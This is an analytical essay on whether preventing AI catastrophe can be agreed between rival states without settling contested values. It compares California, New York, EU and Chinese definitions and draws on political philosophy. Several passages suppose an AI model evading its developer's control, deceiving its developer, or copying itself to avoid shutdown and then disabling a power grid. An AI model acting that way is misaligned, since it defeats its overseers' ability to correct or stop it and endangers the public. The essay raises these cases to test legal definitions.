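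In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people. Their three online experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts differed in content but not tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how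 great its impact would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. If the headlines distracted people, the ratings in the last three rows should fall clearly. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the many comparisons. A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05.

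| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01), first | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01), first | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051), second | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37), second | +0.07 (0.71) |

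As expected, the headlines made people more worried about existential harm. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third. The third experiment's published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that effect, which is consistent with a slight distraction but is evidence against a large one.

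In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that talk of lost jobs or damage to mental health raises public concern, while extinction warnings have not led to sustained mobilization. This conclusion is based partly on message tests with 1,063 people.

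Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people in two Western countries thought just after reading some headlines. They did not measure how companies assign staff or how diplomats fill an agenda, so they do not refute Lazar and Nelson's remark about the "trust and safety" teams. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, therefore goes too far in treating the experiments' result as a reason to presume that claims of distraction are false.

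Another difficulty is that the common-ground argument encourages states to negotiate about catastrophe first and leave their ethical disputes for later. Any neglect of present harms at a summit would therefore be deliberate. Defenders can reply that people harmed by biased software lose nothing when rival states drop a topic they would never have agreed on, and that each country can still regulate bias at home. This reply is convincing only if the rivals would in fact have failed to agree.

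### When an emergency ends the argument

In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared that France was "at war" with the coronavirus. Governments across the world imposed curfews and lockdowns that few could have proposed a year earlier. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson treat the pandemic as a classic example of securitization, the process by which people come to see an issue as an urgent threat that justifies going beyond ordinary politics.

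Ole Wæver developed the idea of securitization in Copenhagen in 1989 and set out a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in 1998. In their account, someone with influence, such as a president, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, such as the nation. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take extraordinary measures that would otherwise meet strong resistance.

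Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some statements change the world instead of describing it. A person who says "I do" at a wedding becomes married by saying it. In the same way, Wæver argued, a leader who calls something a security problem claims a special right to deal with it. The danger may be real, as the virus was, but Wæver worried that leaders can use such claims to strengthen their hold on power and avoid democratic debate. He generally preferred to return issues to normal bargaining, which he called "desecuritization".

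In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organization, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A speech to the European Parliament echoed the statement, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such fears. Once a government accepts that humanity's survival is at stake, an official who questions who should pay for chip controls, or who may read users' conversations, can seem to be delaying efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

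Wang has much the same worry but doesn't use securitization theory. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept that different communities can share while each understands it differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

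This looseness helps people work together. Someone who fears China and someone who fears extinction can both support chip controls in the name of safety. But Wang argues that this hides an important trade-off, because worse relations with China may increase existential risk as much as the controls reduce it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has helped to justify military uses of AI that older safety standards would have ruled out, which would mean that such talk can make AI less safe.

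Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply securitization theory to AI. They coded 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific organizations, experts and news outlets, and found two styles. Threat-based texts name an enemy and call for urgent action, while risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and propose precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times, and 10.67 per cent of its coded passages concerned militarization, compared with 3.34 per cent for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 per cent concerned militarization and 20.32 per cent concerned regulation.

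They class the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based. They class three IDAIS statements as risk-based, because the scientists warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international governance instead of emergency powers. This distinction is probably the best reply to the argument from securitization. Aviation regulators take crashes very seriously, but they certify airliners without emergency powers. Governments could handle the risk of AI catastrophe the same way, with published tests, ordinary laws and a way to appeal.

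Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see limits to this. They think constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves, and that a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. So ordinary politics may be enough for incident reports, but perhaps not for much stronger controls. Other scholars reply that securitization is sometimes justified, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when it is morally right.

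States that want to cooperate have a practical reason to be careful about raising alarm. Baele and Thomson describe Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that calling the epidemic a security threat could attract money and attention, but also favoured national responses at the expense of international cooperation. A warning about AI meant to bring rivals together might likewise favour national responses.

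### Values that states share and values that they dispute

By 2025, critics of technical AI safety disagreed about how broadly to define "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad meaning, while Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore an older engineering one, with democratic institutions setting the limits. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term has already expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of harm.

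Others oppose the wider meaning on political grounds. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the American investor Mike Solana complains that the wider meaning confuses the survival of civilization with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. An expert quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) worries that the public will come to see AI safety as a censorship issue.

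Nearly all these people work in Western countries, and several of the sharpest disagreements are between Americans. These disagreements show that AI safety involves contested values, but not that the Chinese and American governments disagree about those values. Writing a fire code also involves values, because it requires weighing lives against building costs, but officials from rival states could easily agree that a theatre needs more than one exit.

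*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which words appear close to "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The strongest association was with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. The paper concludes that the three are governing different things under the same name.

The Chinese result is less striking than it sounds, because "stability" scored 0.242, only just ahead of "evaluation/testing" at 0.226 and "rights/interests" at 0.225. The texts cover AI policy in general, so they provide little evidence about nerve agents or runaway systems in particular. Guo and Zhang themselves attribute coordination failures to the lack of a shared object, and explicitly not to disagreement over values.

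Some safety rules, such as China's rules on chatbots' political answers, depend on values that the US and Chinese governments dispute. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that Chinese standards call for suspending users who try to generate "illegal, unhealthy information", and that Chinese experts discuss content that could incite "the subversion of state power".

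To show that a measure cannot be separated from the ethical disputes between states, a critic therefore has to show that it rests on a value judgement and that governments disagree about that judgement enough to want different rules. The Chinese rule on subversive content meets both conditions. A rule that chatbots must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent meets only the first, because governments agree with the judgement it rests on, that mass murder is wrong. If a company had to read its users' conversations to enforce that rule, the measure might well meet both.

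## Can "catastrophe" be defined without a contested value judgment?

Legislators who want companies to prevent AI catastrophes first have to decide what counts as one. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which defines "catastrophic risk" and requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage it. Official definitions like this one are a good test of the separability claim because their drafters had to choose exact words and numbers. A definition that rests on a value judgment can still pass the test if rival governments share that judgment.

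### What the official texts cover

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will contribute materially to a large loss. The loss is large enough if over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

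- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025) summarizes the bill's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law also counts serious injuries, so an incident that blinded 51 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold.

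New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, will take effect in January 2027. It has the same definition as California's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's legislators adopted the definition to bring the two laws into line, so the match is not evidence that the two states reached the same view independently. Their original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages.

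The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, must assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition.

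China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from September 2025, does not define catastrophe. It sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society and the environment. The many risks it lists include the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes human control, and disruption of employment.

| Text | Operative term | Smallest harm that counts | Who judges whether a model is safe enough |
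|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws | "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The developer, under a framework it must publish and follow |
| New York's original bill | "critical harm" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages | The developer, and a court if the state sues |
| EU AI Act and code | "systemic risk" | No number, but a "significant impact" | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
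| China's framework | A list of risks | No number | Left to other rules, such as those on filing chatbots |

### Which losses count

If a faulty AI trading program wiped $2 trillion off share prices in an afternoon, pensioners who lost their savings might consider it a catastrophe, but California's law would not. The law does not treat a fall in the value of shares as property damage. It also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. According to the California Assembly Committee, legislators added these exemptions to address opponents' concerns after the state Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

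The European definition includes harm to fundamental rights. If employers across Europe relied on one company's model and it led them to reject disabled applicants, this could be a systemic risk even though nobody was physically injured. California's definition would not cover it.

Measurement can't settle whether such discrimination is worse than an attack that injures 51 people. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to describe such choices. Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, although they differ greatly in kind and it may matter very much which one we choose. People then have to commit to one. On this view, California and the European Union have made different commitments, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

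In an international agreement, China would hardly accept an exemption for the US federal government alone. The agreement could instead exempt the lawful activity of both governments. Both might readily accept this, since each would keep its freedom of action and neither would have to discuss the other's police or army. But it would leave people without protection from whatever their own government had made lawful. Drafters can avoid a dispute over values by leaving out the disputed harm, but this favours the negotiating governments.

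### How large and how likely a loss must be

If a model helped a terrorist injure 70 people with nerve gas, the attack would meet California's threshold of 50 people but not the threshold of 100 in New York's original bill. Officials need a cut-off so that they and the companies know which cases to handle, but there is no deep moral difference between 50 people and 100. The higher threshold therefore gives little reason to think that New York's legislators cared less about the victims.

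Combining the two thresholds involves more judgement. If we treat a loss of $1 billion as equivalent to the death or serious injury of 50 people, each victim corresponds to $20 million of property. The legislators may not have intended this exchange rate, but a government that gave property less weight would choose a different pair of numbers.

The words "single incident" matter more than either number. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent stole $200 from each of six million people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. New York's original bill had no single-incident requirement, so these thefts together could have counted as critical harm. Under the final law, a court would have to decide whether they were a single incident.

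Legislators also disagreed about near misses. Companies in California and New York must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that recovered an escaped model before anyone was hurt would not have to report the escape as a loss of control, but might have to report it under another heading if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's original bill covered the escape of a model's weights even if nobody was harmed, provided the event was demonstrable evidence of increased danger. People who fear loss of control have good reason to prefer the original wording, because once such an event has killed someone it may be too late to learn from it.

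Specifying how likely a loss must be is even harder. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 100,000 people, which averages 100 deaths a year. Some people would call this risk intolerable, and others would accept it for a model that doctors used to save thousands of lives. California's law requires the risk to be "material" but gives no probability and, as the committee notes, sets no particular standard for the developer's assessment.

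European lawmakers partly avoid estimating such probabilities by using computing power as a warning sign. They presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law applies above 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would get extra scrutiny in Europe but not in California. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Researchers can test how well computing power predicts danger, but not how many harmless models a government should burden to catch one dangerous model.

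### Who has to prove danger or safety

Two governments could agree completely on what a catastrophe is and on what a model's tests found, and still reach opposite decisions about its release, because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose experts test a new model and still cannot tell whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. The developer cannot release the model if it has to prove that the model is safe, but it can if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous.

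New York's original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

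The amended law has no such prohibition. Developers must publish their own safety framework and follow it, and the maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. A company would probably comply if it honestly published a weak framework that covered the required topics and then followed it.

In the European Union, the developer has more to prove. According to the consultancy EY (2025), a company whose model has high-impact capabilities may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The European Commission then decides whether the company has given enough evidence.

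Dobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over the burden of proof between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition program, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the program to accept less certain matches than Amazon recommended for such a sensitive task.

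Both sides could accept that false matches were harmful. They disagreed about whether Amazon had to make a program that was safe even when police used it carelessly, or whether the police had to learn to use it properly. A similar question arises when a terrorist tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards.

Much of the bargaining over SB 53 concerned such burdens too. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The companies that opposed the bill probably objected mainly to its requirements and the penalties for violating them; they are unlikely to have thought mass deaths acceptable.

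Democracies are themselves divided over the burden of proof. The European Union requires companies to satisfy officials, as China does under its filing rule for chatbots, while California and New York mostly rely on publication. The United States might therefore find it as hard to agree with the European Union on this as with China.

### Four cases

It is easier to see how far the definitions agree if we apply them to the same events.

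- **Epidemic:** an extremist uses a frontier model's expert advice to make and release a virus, which kills 10,000 people.
- **Power grid:** a model copies itself to other computers to avoid shutdown and then disables a regional power grid for two weeks.
- **Surveillance:** a government lawfully uses AI to read everyone's messages, and its opponents can never organize against it again.
- **Unemployment:** over 15 years, AI takes a third of all jobs, although no company breaks the law and no model malfunctions.

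| Case | California and New York | European Union | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Power grid | Covered if the losses are large enough | Covered | Covered |
| Surveillance | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Unemployment | Not covered | Arguable | Covered as a social risk |

All the texts cover the epidemic. The American laws exempt information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, so a company might argue that its model had only repeated what was in textbooks. This argument would be weak if the model had corrected the extremist's mistakes step by step, as an expert would. In the power grid case, spoiled food and burnt-out transformers count as property damage, but lost wages probably do not. If 51 patients died when their hospitals lost power, however, the outage would meet the threshold without counting any property damage.

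The surveillance case falls outside the American laws even if we ignore the exemption for the federal government, because the model does none of the three listed things. The words "fundamental rights" in the European definition seem to fit the case well, but the Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so the government would have an easy defence. China's framework covers leaks of personal data and threats to social order, but has no category for a government that uses AI to stay in power.

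China's official list covers unemployment, but California's law does not. A European regulator could perhaps treat unemployment as harm to "society as a whole", but it is not one of the four risks named in the code.

These comparisons need some caution because the American laws define a catastrophe, while the Chinese framework lists risks of every size. It may well include unemployment as a serious risk without equating it with an epidemic. The agreement on the epidemic and the power grid is more informative, because broad and narrow texts include both. It fits the common-ground argument quite closely, since nearly every government would want to prevent these harms and none would have to admit that its own conduct is the danger.

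### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The two disputed cases have no single moment of disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that people who think about existential risk have focused on sudden events and neglected gradual ones. In a decisive risk, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system, causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that a further shock causes such a collapse.

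Kasirzadeh imagines a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations. In the power grid case, for example, a two-week power cut would be terrible for a healthy country, but neighbours would help each other and believe the government's announcements. If a third of the population had no work, fake videos had destroyed trust in the news, and the government had driven out everyone willing to tell it bad news, the same power cut might start a collapse the country never recovered from.

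If Kasirzadeh is right, a law that counts only losses from single incidents would miss much of the danger. Officials would record the power cut but overlook the years of accumulated damage that had made it fatal. Diplomats who exclude surveillance and unemployment from a treaty are therefore setting aside an ethical dispute and also assuming that these harms do not contribute to catastrophes. Two governments with identical values could disagree about that assumption.

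One objection is that almost any social problem might contribute to a collapse, so a treaty on accumulative risk would have to cover nearly everything, and it would be hard to tell which government had broken it. This is a good reason to keep treaties narrow, but it does not show that gradual collapse is unlikely. A sudden shock appears in both of Kasirzadeh's scenarios, so even a government that worries mainly about gradual decline has a reason to sign an agreement to prevent sudden disasters, as long as it does not treat that agreement as sufficient.

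### Is a narrow definition arbitrary?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the line between catastrophes and lesser harms is a poor one, and suggest that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that researchers already study. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, and judge each candidate by how well it explains what typical research in the field has in common and helps to reduce harm.

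For the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, because both were in its training data. A definition limited to future catastrophes would separate research on harms that share a cause.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In one, people choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. In another, they choose by how much catastrophic harm from future systems each is likely to prevent, and so automatically give low priority to projects on present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community would prevent more harm. If work on catastrophes is the most valuable, members of the first community can still put it first, but they have to make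 the case for it.

The comparison is a little too favourable to the broad definition because it assumes a community that chooses well among all harms. Real people with a broad remit may spread their efforts too thinly or follow whatever is in the news. A specialized group can sometimes do better, for the same reason that hospitals have separate burns units. Still, the argument is a good case against using the word "safety" to decide which researchers get money or are included in discussions.

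It is a weaker case against narrow treaties, because diplomats need a definition that rivals will accept and officials can apply to an event without a long argument. If we choose concepts by their purposes, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, we may need a broad one for organizing research and a narrow one for negotiating with a rival.

In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that safety researchers largely assume an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it. A team can measure how often a chatbot gives useful advice on nerve agents, but the measurement doesn't explain why nerve agents are bad. So somebody has to make a value judgement before the engineering starts, even under the narrowest definition.

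### The example of poison

Like "catastrophe", the word "poison" depends on a value judgement. A poison is a substance that harms living things, and we cannot say what harms them without some idea of what being well means for them. Yet Chinese and American chemists agree that cyanide is a poison. They might disagree about whether alcohol is one, but that gives them no reason to doubt that cyanide is.

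The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules in general, saying they have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars, but people may argue about roller skates. Defenders of common ground can say the same about "catastrophe", with the epidemic and the power grid in the core and surveillance and unemployment in the penumbra. The official texts support them.

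States have already made a treaty on this basis, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It defines a toxic chemical by its capacity to cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and nearly every state has joined, including China, Russia and the United States. Tear gas was a doubtful case, and the convention bans it as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters at home. As with California's exemption for the federal government, states agreed partly by leaving out something they wanted to keep doing.

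The comparison with poisons is less helpful on the burden of proof. Americans and Europeans have much the same idea of what a poison is but have long regulated new chemicals differently. Under a 1976 American law, regulators generally had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before they could restrict it, and Congress took 40 years to strengthen the rules. Under European rules that took effect in 2007, companies generally have to supply safety data before they can sell a chemical in quantity. As with a new chemical, nobody yet knows whether a new AI model is dangerous. China and the United States could therefore agree that an AI-assisted epidemic would be a catastrophe and still have to negotiate who must show that the next model won't help cause one.

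## Is survival a value that everyone shares?

Defenders of common ground argue that all states fear an AI catastrophe because nearly everyone wants to stay alive. But people can value survival without ranking it first. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child values her own life and risks it anyway. The common-ground argument rests on governments valuing survival, but how much they will give up to prevent a catastrophe depends on how high they rank survival among their goals.

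### Hobbes and Hart on the wish to live

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) during the English Civil War. He imagines people living without a government. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with allies. Each therefore has reason to fear the others and to strike first. Fear of death makes them want peace, so they give up most of their freedom to a ruler who can protect them all, but they keep the right to defend their own lives. Hobbes thinks even a justly condemned man may resist his executioner, because nobody can make a binding promise to let himself be killed.

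The wish to live gave Hobbes a starting point that didn't depend on who was right about God. But he knew that people don't always put survival first, and observed that most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged.

H. L. A. Hart gives a more modest version of the argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect in the human good, and Aquinas included the knowledge of God. People dispute both, so Hart starts from survival alone. He treats most people's wish to live as a plain fact that could have been otherwise. He adds that anyone who discusses how people should live together has to assume this, unless they are discussing a group whose members want to die.

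Hart then lists five truisms:

- People are vulnerable to attack.
- They are approximately equal, since even the strongest must sleep.
- Their altruism is limited, so they are neither angels nor devils.
- Food, clothes and shelter are scarce.
- Some people lack the understanding or strength of will to respect rules that benefit them in the long run.

Given these facts, people who want to survive have reason to adopt rules that forbid violence, protect some form of property and make promises binding, and to punish cheats. Hart calls this the minimum content of natural law. If people had shells that no weapon could pierce, a rule against killing would lose its most obvious purpose.

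The common-ground argument also derives rules from a shared aim and some facts, without requiring a shared view of the good life. But Hart describes two limits that matter for AI. One is that a society can survive without protecting everyone in it. Slave owners respected each other's lives and used their combined power to hold down their slaves. Two governments could likewise agree on rules that protect themselves and their supporters but leave everyone else exposed.

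The other limit is that states are much less equal than people. Hart thought that differences in strength had for centuries made organized sanctions between states impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open whether nuclear weapons would change this once every state could have them. China and the United States may be equal enough to gain from mutual restraint in AI, but a small country can do little to threaten either.

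Hart also imagines people so strong, and so able to go without rest, that they would gain little from restraint towards others. A very capable AI system outside human control might be in that position. People might then have nothing to bargain with, which is a good reason to prevent loss of control.

### Jonas and the people who do not exist yet

Hobbes and Hart begin with people who are alive now. Someone who expects to die in 40 years could satisfy their own wish to live without caring whether humanity ends in 200 years. The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) why they should care.

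According to Jonas, earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human power did not reach much further. Modern technology can damage the whole planet and harm people who are not yet born. He therefore proposed a new imperative, one version of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it mainly to governments, since private individuals rarely have that much power.

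Jonas thought that Immanuel Kant's ethics could not supply a duty to keep humanity going. Kant asks whether everyone could act on your principle without contradiction. If everybody made false promises, for example, nobody would believe a promise, and false promises would stop working. But Jonas points out that there is no contradiction in a generation securing its own happiness by preventing later generations from existing. The duty must therefore have another basis, which he believed could only be metaphysical.

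In 1972 Jonas admitted that he had not worked out what that basis was. Fear works well against dangers close enough to hit us, he wrote, but fails against distant ones. He wondered whether any ethics could be strong enough without a sense of the sacred, although he thought people could no longer count on religion to provide it. His later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, grounds the duty in metaphysics instead of religion. Its model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn, whose helplessness is enough to show that someone ought to care for it.

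Jonas's duty is stronger than Hart's minimum, so it is easier to dispute. He argues that not knowing where a technology will lead is itself a reason for restraint. This would place the burden of proof on AI developers, and many of them would reject that burden. He also wants to preserve "genuine human life", which is more than bare survival. He worried that schools might drug children to make them learn and that doctors might calm aggressive people with electrodes, because he thought such methods turn responsible people into programmed ones. On that view, a healthy population that let AI systems manage its every decision might already have lost what Jonas wanted to protect. China and the United States would find it much harder to agree on what makes a life genuine than on the need to prevent deaths in an epidemic.

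### Confucian and Jewish grounds

In Confucian thought, concern for later generations begins in the family. The *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that we receive our bodies from our parents and must not injure them. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, is usually translated as saying that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no descendants. Human extinction would end every family line and leave nobody to honour the dead. A Confucian can therefore care about the distant future without accepting Jonas's metaphysics.

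Confucian thinkers, however, did not rank survival first. Mencius says that he likes both fish and bear's paw, a delicacy, but would choose the bear's paw if he couldn't have both. He also wants both life and righteousness, and would give up life if he had to choose. In the *Analects*, a student asks Confucius what a government should give up if it cannot keep all three of its weapons, its food and the people's trust. Confucius would give up the weapons first and then the food, because everyone dies in the end, but no state can last without the people's trust.

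Jewish law has a similar structure but a more exact ranking. Saving a life takes priority over nearly every commandment, so a doctor may drive to an emergency on the Sabbath. But the rabbis of the Talmud made three exceptions, and held that a Jew should die rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual offences.

These exceptions do little to weaken the common-ground argument. Followers of either tradition could fully support testing a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens, because the test does not require anyone to commit murder or abandon righteousness. Ancient texts are weak evidence of what today's officials believe, but they show that concern for survival is not unique to modern Western philosophy.

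### Martyrs, anti-natalists and believers in an end time

Martyrs give up their own lives, but they are not good evidence that anyone is indifferent to humanity's survival. In 203, Roman officials in Carthage executed Vibia Perpetua, a young mother, after she refused to offer a sacrifice for the emperors' welfare. She ranked her faith above her life, but she did not want other people to die, and the Christians who preserved her story wanted their community to live on.

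The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that humanity ought to die out. His argument depends on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over even a happy life, and no disadvantage. Critics usually attack the asymmetry by asking why somebody must exist for the absence of pleasure to be bad if nobody has to exist for the absence of pain to be good.

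Even someone who accepts Benatar's argument has a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe. Benatar wants people to stop having children, but he distinguishes this from killing people who are already alive. He thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. He disagrees with Jonas about whether it would be wrong for humanity to die out slowly and voluntarily, but like Jonas, he opposes killing people who want to live, as an engineered virus would.

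Religious believers who expect God to end the present world also have little reason to welcome such a virus. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues note in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) that many apocalyptic traditions describe terrible but temporary upheavals, not a permanent end of humankind. Many believers also leave the timing to God and would think it wrong to hasten the end.

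Not everyone wants humanity to survive peacefully. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group whose leader prophesied Armageddon, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Such exceptions give governments a stronger reason to cooperate.

### Russell and Hook on survival and freedom

Bertrand Russell made a common-ground argument about nuclear weapons in the preface to *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He hoped to find ways to peace that Communist, NATO and uncommitted nations could all accept, and he called his opinions of their political systems irrelevant to the danger. The American philosopher Sidney Hook thought those systems were highly relevant. The two had already argued in the *New Leader*, an American magazine that published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" in July 1958.

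Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, replies to people who said they would prefer human extinction to a Communist victory. They liked to quote Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who had demanded liberty or death. Russell argues that Henry's death might have helped others to become free, whereas nuclear war could not produce ordered liberty for anybody. People had eventually reformed or swept away terrible tyrannies in the past, he argues, so a Communist world could improve, but extinction would rule out any improvement. Russell says the same to Communists who would prefer extinction to defeat. He adds that people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel had a right not to be killed in it.

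Hook (1962), in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in *Partisan Review*, objects to the idea that survival justifies any conduct, however immoral. He argues that even if a ship is sinking and everyone aboard will probably drown, people may not behave like beasts in the rush to the lifeboats. He adds that if fear of nuclear war justified giving in to the Soviet Union, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to resist evils that their successors found tolerable.

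Hook also denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender, and warned that it might end up "both Red and Dead". He believed that Soviet leaders would never start a war unless they expected to win it easily, so a strong West could keep both its freedom and the peace. Relying on strength in this way works only if Soviet leaders want to survive, and Hook wrote that no one wants to be vaporized. The two philosophers therefore agreed that people on both sides valued survival, but disagreed about how much freedom one should give up for it and which policy would make survival more likely.

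The first disagreement can change what people choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a free life is worth 100 points, annihilation 0, and life under tyranny something in between. Someone who gives tyranny 95 points should resist only if the risk of annihilation is below 5 per cent, because at a 5 per cent risk resisting is also worth 95 points on average. Someone who gives tyranny 40 points should resist at any risk below 60 per cent. Both prefer tyranny to annihilation, yet they would choose differently at every risk between 5 and 60 per cent.

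American Christians had much the same dispute over how highly to rank survival. A cover story in the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today* attacked Russell's preference for Communist domination over nuclear war. In the journal *Worldview*, *Liberty or Death* examined the diplomat George Kennan's argument that the religious conscience must reject a possible destruction of the human race, and criticized him for reducing the matter to an absolute either-or. According to *The Great Debate*, also in *Worldview*, the Catholic theologian John Courtney Murray held that the traditional doctrine of just war was as relevant as it had been before Hiroshima.

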